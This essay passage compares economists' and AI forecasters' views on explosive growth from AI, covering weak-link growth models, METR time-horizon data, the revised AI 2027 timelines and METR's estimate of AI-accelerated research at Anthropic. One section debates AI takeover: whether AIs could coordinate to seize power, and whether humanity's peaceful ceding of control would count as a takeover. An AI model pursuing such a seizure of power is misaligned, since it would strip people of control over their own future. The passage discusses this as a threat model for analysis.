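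This is good evidence about medicine but weak evidence about AI research, which people do mostly on computers. Erdil made a better argument about AI research in the interview. He said that tests of AI research skill use compact problems with clear scores, whereas real researchers work in huge code bases from vague instructions. Besiroglu added that models were poor at judging which direction would make later discoveries possible. He thinks a remote worker needs these same missing abilities, so on his view automated AI researchers and automated office workers should arrive at about the same time.

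Critics of the essay have given several reasons to expect AI research to be automated earlier. AI researchers are very expensive to employ, so companies gain a lot by replacing them. Research also tolerates failure better than surgery does, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. It faces little regulation, and AI companies understand the work and own records of how their staff do it. Governments competing for military power might also prioritise automating research, even if it added less to total output. Barnett replied with a more exact thesis, that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. That claim about output is defensible, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing.

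In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect an intelligence explosion first, followed by a slower industrial explosion that begins with AI directing human workers. Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order. Both pairs think physical production takes longer to speed up, so they disagree mainly about whether AI can advance far ahead of the rest of the economy before it catches up.

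### Tasks that resist automation

Nine months after Besiroglu asked economists for numbers, Jones and Tonetti (2026) provided some in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat the economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution well below 1, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output. In their January simulation, automation speeds up growth, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than on the old trend.

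In March Jones and Tonetti added a much faster scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer sector. Jones updated both scenarios in a talk in May.

| Version (2026) | Output above trend in 2040 | Output above trend in 2060 | Growth rate in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | – |
| March | 3% | 13% | about 10% |
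| May | 4% | 15% | 13% |

Even the fastest of these is less than half of Besiroglu's 30%. But in the March version of the fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is an artefact of the mathematics that indicates explosive growth. So the two sides agree that automating everything would produce explosive growth, but disagree about how long the last tasks will remain unautomated.

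Their formula also implies that automating remote work alone would have little effect. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Erdil had objected that calculations of this kind leave out displaced workers moving into the remaining jobs. Software engineers, for example, might become physical workers. The right-hand column below adds this movement of workers to the formula, on the generous assumption that they would be as good at their new jobs as the people already doing them.

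| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | One-off gain in output, no one changes jobs | One-off gain, displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti, March) | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 (Jones and Tonetti, January) | 50% | 100% |
| 0.61 | 89% | 157% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 368% |

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Epoch uses the third value in GATE, its model of AI automation. With that value, if workers moved and the change took a decade, output would rise by about 10% a year. Growth of 30% a year would last less than four years. Erdil is right that moving workers makes a large difference, but a drop-in remote worker in 2040 would not by itself bring lasting explosive growth. Such growth would also require robots, or a burst of research that made the remaining work far more productive, and Besiroglu's date covers neither.

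He had answered a looser version of the weak-links argument in the interview. Economists often cite the O-ring model, named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, in which output is the product of many inputs and one failed input ruins the whole output. Besiroglu pointed out that multiplying inputs is a favorable assumption for growth, because output can rise without limit even if one input stays fixed. Jones and Tonetti's tasks are harder to substitute for one another than the O-ring model's inputs, so his answer does not apply to them. He gave a talk at Stanford on the same disagreement in October 2025, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025), but he has no known reply to Jones and Tonetti's paper.

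Coey (2026) replies in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, although inventors would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and no separate feedback loop for AI. A second reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), argues that the elasticity hardly matters once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. That forecast assumes general-purpose robots around 2030, a much bolder prediction than Besiroglu's.

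Coey's criticism is more damaging. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to seventy years in which each machine took over particular tasks, or at most one kind of job such as operating a lift, and none could learn as wide a range of new work as a person can. They also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call heroic. Their slow scenario is a reasonable forecast if AI resembles earlier machines, but it can't show that AI will resemble them.

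### Deployment

If Besiroglu and Erdil are right, AI companies have to release their systems widely before they are finished, because wide use helps to finish them. Erdil pointed out that language models learned from text that people across the whole economy had put on the internet over some thirty years. No comparable data exists for many of the skills that AI still lacks, and he thinks the most efficient way to collect it is to put AI systems to work. ChatGPT already collects a little when it shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Deployment also brings in the income that pays for chips, power and factories.

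*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its growth model, tasks that attract capital generate data, and the data make further automation possible. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, scarcity draws capital to the weak links, which are the tasks with little data, and automation eventually spreads to all tasks. The model does not estimate how many years that would take.

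Erdil concedes that companies must reorganise to get much out of current AI, which could slow adoption. He expects a true drop-in worker to be easier to adopt, since firms already know how to take on new staff and even a difficult job seldom takes more than six months to learn.

Politics is a less predictable obstacle. Besiroglu thinks the gains from deployment are so large that support for it could be very deep. Wages could stay high for a while, he said, and the many Americans who own homes or retirement accounts would see them soar in value. But in their essay, Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale before growth takes off, and public opinion to change profoundly as a result. People would then be voting on AI after the job losses had begun but before most of the gains had arrived, which makes deep support harder to assume.

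Erdil considers regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth, and told Patel that putting the chance of worldwide rules preventing it at 10% or even 20% would not be unreasonable. But he thinks the United States could grow explosively even if the rest of the world refused to adopt AI. If so, regulation would prevent explosive growth only if nearly every large economy imposed it.

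## The AI 2027 dispute and the evidence since April 2025

*AI 2027* describes a route to explosive growth that does not require broad deployment first, since most of the economy changes only after superhuman AI exists. Besiroglu and Erdil doubt that fast progress on coding tasks means AI will soon do whole jobs. They also doubt that AIs would build an economy largely separate from the human one.

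### From coding tasks to whole jobs

Patel argued for extrapolation using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In April 2025, time horizons seemed to be doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would complete tasks that take people a month or more by 2030.

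Erdil objected that such tasks are far tidier than real research. One task was to get the lowest possible error on a given dataset, and another was to repair a model after someone had scrambled part of its internals. Patel suggested that winning at the strategy game StarCraft already took some long-term agency. Erdil replied that a program can plan well in one narrow environment without being able to do so in general.

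AI 2027 relies on the same trend, but its forecast also depends on a guess about how long a time horizon amounts to full automation. In late 2025 Kokotajlo thought an AI that could replace a company's programmers would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. His co-author Eli Lifland put the requirement at about 125 years, as a reader noted in a discussion with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. At the doubling time of five and a half months that they then assumed, the time horizon would take about two and a half years to grow from three years to 125, which is roughly the difference between the two men's forecasts. A requirement longer than any career makes most sense if test tasks are much easier than real work of the same length, which is close to Erdil's point.

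### A separate robot economy

Even if AI could do whole jobs, it would still need factories. Patel asked why those factories had to be part of the ordinary economy. He imagined a "Shenzhen" in the desert, where robot factories build more robot factories, along with whatever laboratories the AIs need. That area might grow at 10,000% a year while the rest of the world carried on as before.

Erdil said this looked much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because hardware would grow along with software. He still thought it was a poor way to proceed, because chipmaking draws on materials and suppliers worldwide, and duplicating that network in one place would be even harder than expanding it where it is. A closed-off economy would also lack the data that broad deployment supplies. He accepted that the smallest workable loop could be much smaller than the world, though probably not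 as small as one city. He thought people imagine narrow build-outs because they expect regulation to block wide ones, an expectation they draw from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, none of which would have doubled the economy.

Kokotajlo had given Patel a different challenge. He was willing to set aside how fast AIs could invent exotic technology, but he wanted to know when they would control more physical power than humans, whether through research or ordinary investment. Erdil asked why anyone would picture a separate AI economy, and guessed that the idea came from believing in a software-only singularity. Besiroglu said AIs would do much better using existing markets and supply chains than setting up "on some island somewhere".

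This argument concerns efficiency, whereas Kokotajlo had asked about control. Patel pointed out that the East India Company traded within India's economy and relied on Indian labour, and still took over. Erdil conceded that AIs would eventually do most of the work and could probably seize power if they all coordinated, but he doubted that they would. By then they would already receive nearly all income, so they would gain little by taking the rest, and wrecking the rules they had developed under would harm them. He also questioned whether AIs would act as a class, since young people don't. Patel thought copies of one model might act together more easily than people do.

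Besiroglu argued that for conflicting values to cause a war, the sides usually must also misjudge each other's strength or hold something sacred that they refuse to trade. Otherwise both would be better off settling. Patel replied that an outmatched humanity might accept meagre concessions without a fight, which would still be a takeover. Besiroglu said a peaceful shift worried him much less, since people could benefit from a far larger economy. So he and Kokotajlo differ partly over what counts as a bad outcome, and a later date for AGI would not resolve that.

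### How the authors' dates moved

The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. *Introducing AI 2027*, the accompanying essay, called it something like an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later.

In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier one had. Kokotajlo said his own forecast had moved by closer to two years. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to 75% in July. By then their dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents.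 Kokotajlo also cut his required time horizon from three years to one because a new Claude model impressed him.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | early 2030s |
| December 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
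| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They all now think that an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This milestone is close to Besiroglu's drop-in remote worker, which he expects around 2040.

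They used several methods. Extrapolating recent gains in AI's research judgement gave a date in 2027, and extrapolating how much AI companies' staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's November estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, gave February 2027. METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the change. It had surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by then. They have moved their dates by years in both directions within twelve months, which is an honest response to evidence, but their latest date deserves a wide margin of error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of the 2027 researcher somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence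 by 2030.

### The tests Besiroglu set himself

When Patel asked what would change his guests' minds, Besiroglu described an AI that downloads an arbitrary new video game and plays it to the end. The game would have to be released after the model's training cutoff, with no tutorials or discussion of earlier versions online. He said this would be a "substantial update" because it would combine long-term action, sight and reasoning outside any familiar software environment. No known public result meets all of those conditions. METR's findings of longer time horizons are not equivalent evidence, since they come largely from software work, which he had treated separately.

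His other test was OpenAI's revenue. He said $500 billion would shift his view "quite a lot", but $100 billion, which he gave about a 40% chance without naming a date, would not. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) puts the company's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, barely changed in two months and about 20% below the company's own expectations. The figure comes from anonymous sources, and annualized revenue is a loose measure that may extrapolate a full year from a single good month or even a day.

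OpenAI is therefore halfway to the lower figure and a tenth of the way to the $500 billion that matters. But the test depends on a company that has lost ground to its rivals. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that the combined revenue of the leading developers (excluding Google's Gemini) was growing faster each year. OpenAI would reach $500 billion in about two years if its revenue returned to tripling annually, or in a little over three if it only doubled, both long before 2040.

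Besiroglu also said in April 2025 that models solved mathematical problems well but were poor at devising new conceptual schemes that help the field advance. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a concept even slightly interesting to a mathematician. When Patel objected that such models had existed for only six months, Besiroglu answered that six months was a long time, given how much mathematical text they had produced.

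Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 reinforcement learning had driven gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Better problem-solving does not by itself show that models can devise new concepts, and Besiroglu could add that Moravec's paradox predicts early success in mathematics. But he had given mathematical invention as an example of an ability that AI lacked and would need for AI research, so an AI that could invent new mathematics would remove one of his reasons for thinking automated researchers are far away.

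### Is AI progress speeding up?

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend that Erdil declined to extrapolate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If horizons had doubled every seven months from about an hour in March 2025, they would have reached only about seven hours. If the faster rate continued, they would reach a month of full-time work in the second half of 2027.

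The same update gives Erdil and Besiroglu some support. According to Newsroom America, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like these, and to others such as choosing a research direction, because success is vague or slow to appear. Besiroglu described almost exactly this weakness in 2025.

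The most direct evidence on the feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

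Forecasters did not generally expect so large a change. In a pilot survey from August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. A twofold acceleration in 2026 is smaller than that, but it comes more than two years before the survey's deadline.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the speed-up is 90%, taking 80% of it means AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI 2027 authors used in their model, but with the 1.4 estimate, a 40% speed-up, the result is only about 1.3 times.

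### Software gains or more compute?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy likewise requires a doubling that plausibly comes from AI doing research and not from extra compute. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The company said on 10 November that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

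This is evidence against the simplest form of Besiroglu's argument, in which software progress speeds up only when compute does. It does not show how much software could improve on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock kept growing throughout.

The missing figure is how much AI has increased effective research labour at Anthropic, and the earlier worked example helps to show why it matters. Besiroglu thinks software and compute have contributed about equally to AI progress. If compute's contribution has kept its old pace, AI must have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If software progress is also proportional to research input, σ is 0.7, and labour and compute have equal weights, that 2.4-fold gain takes ten times as much research labour, and no amount of labour could raise the gain above fivefold. With a compute weight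 of 0.18, it takes only three times as much labour, and the limit is 53-fold. So if effective labour has only tripled, compute is a looser constraint than Besiroglu believes, but if it has grown tenfold, a tight compute bottleneck would produce the same speed-up as progress approached its limit.

METR found no sign of such a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the absence of observed bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns among its main conclusions. That counts against a ceiling close to today's pace, but a ceiling would be hard to detect at a company whose chip supply is still growing.

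The causes of an earlier speed-up are just as hard to separate. *METR Time Horizons* argues that time horizons grew faster than compute in 2024 and 2025 because companies learned how to scale up reinforcement learning, which used only a fraction of their training compute. On that reading, AI depends less on total compute than people had believed. However, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow faster than the total only until it makes up a large share of it. Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, when developers were increasing both reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer each question. One of its four measures, which allows models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

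### Output outside the AI companies

If bottlenecks are as common as Besiroglu and Erdil think, large gains in one activity should shrink before they reach the final product. Sales figures are not a test of this, because they measure what customers pay for AI, not what customers produce with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Patel had argued that $100 billion in revenue would be good evidence that AI was accomplishing people's goals. Besiroglu answered that people pay that much for all sorts of things, and Erdil pointed out that they pay trillions for oil.

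At Anthropic, AI help does seem to lead to a better model. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If AI research keeps speeding up and other industries do not, it will pull ahead of the wider economy, as Davidson and Kokotajlo expect but Erdil and Barnett do not.
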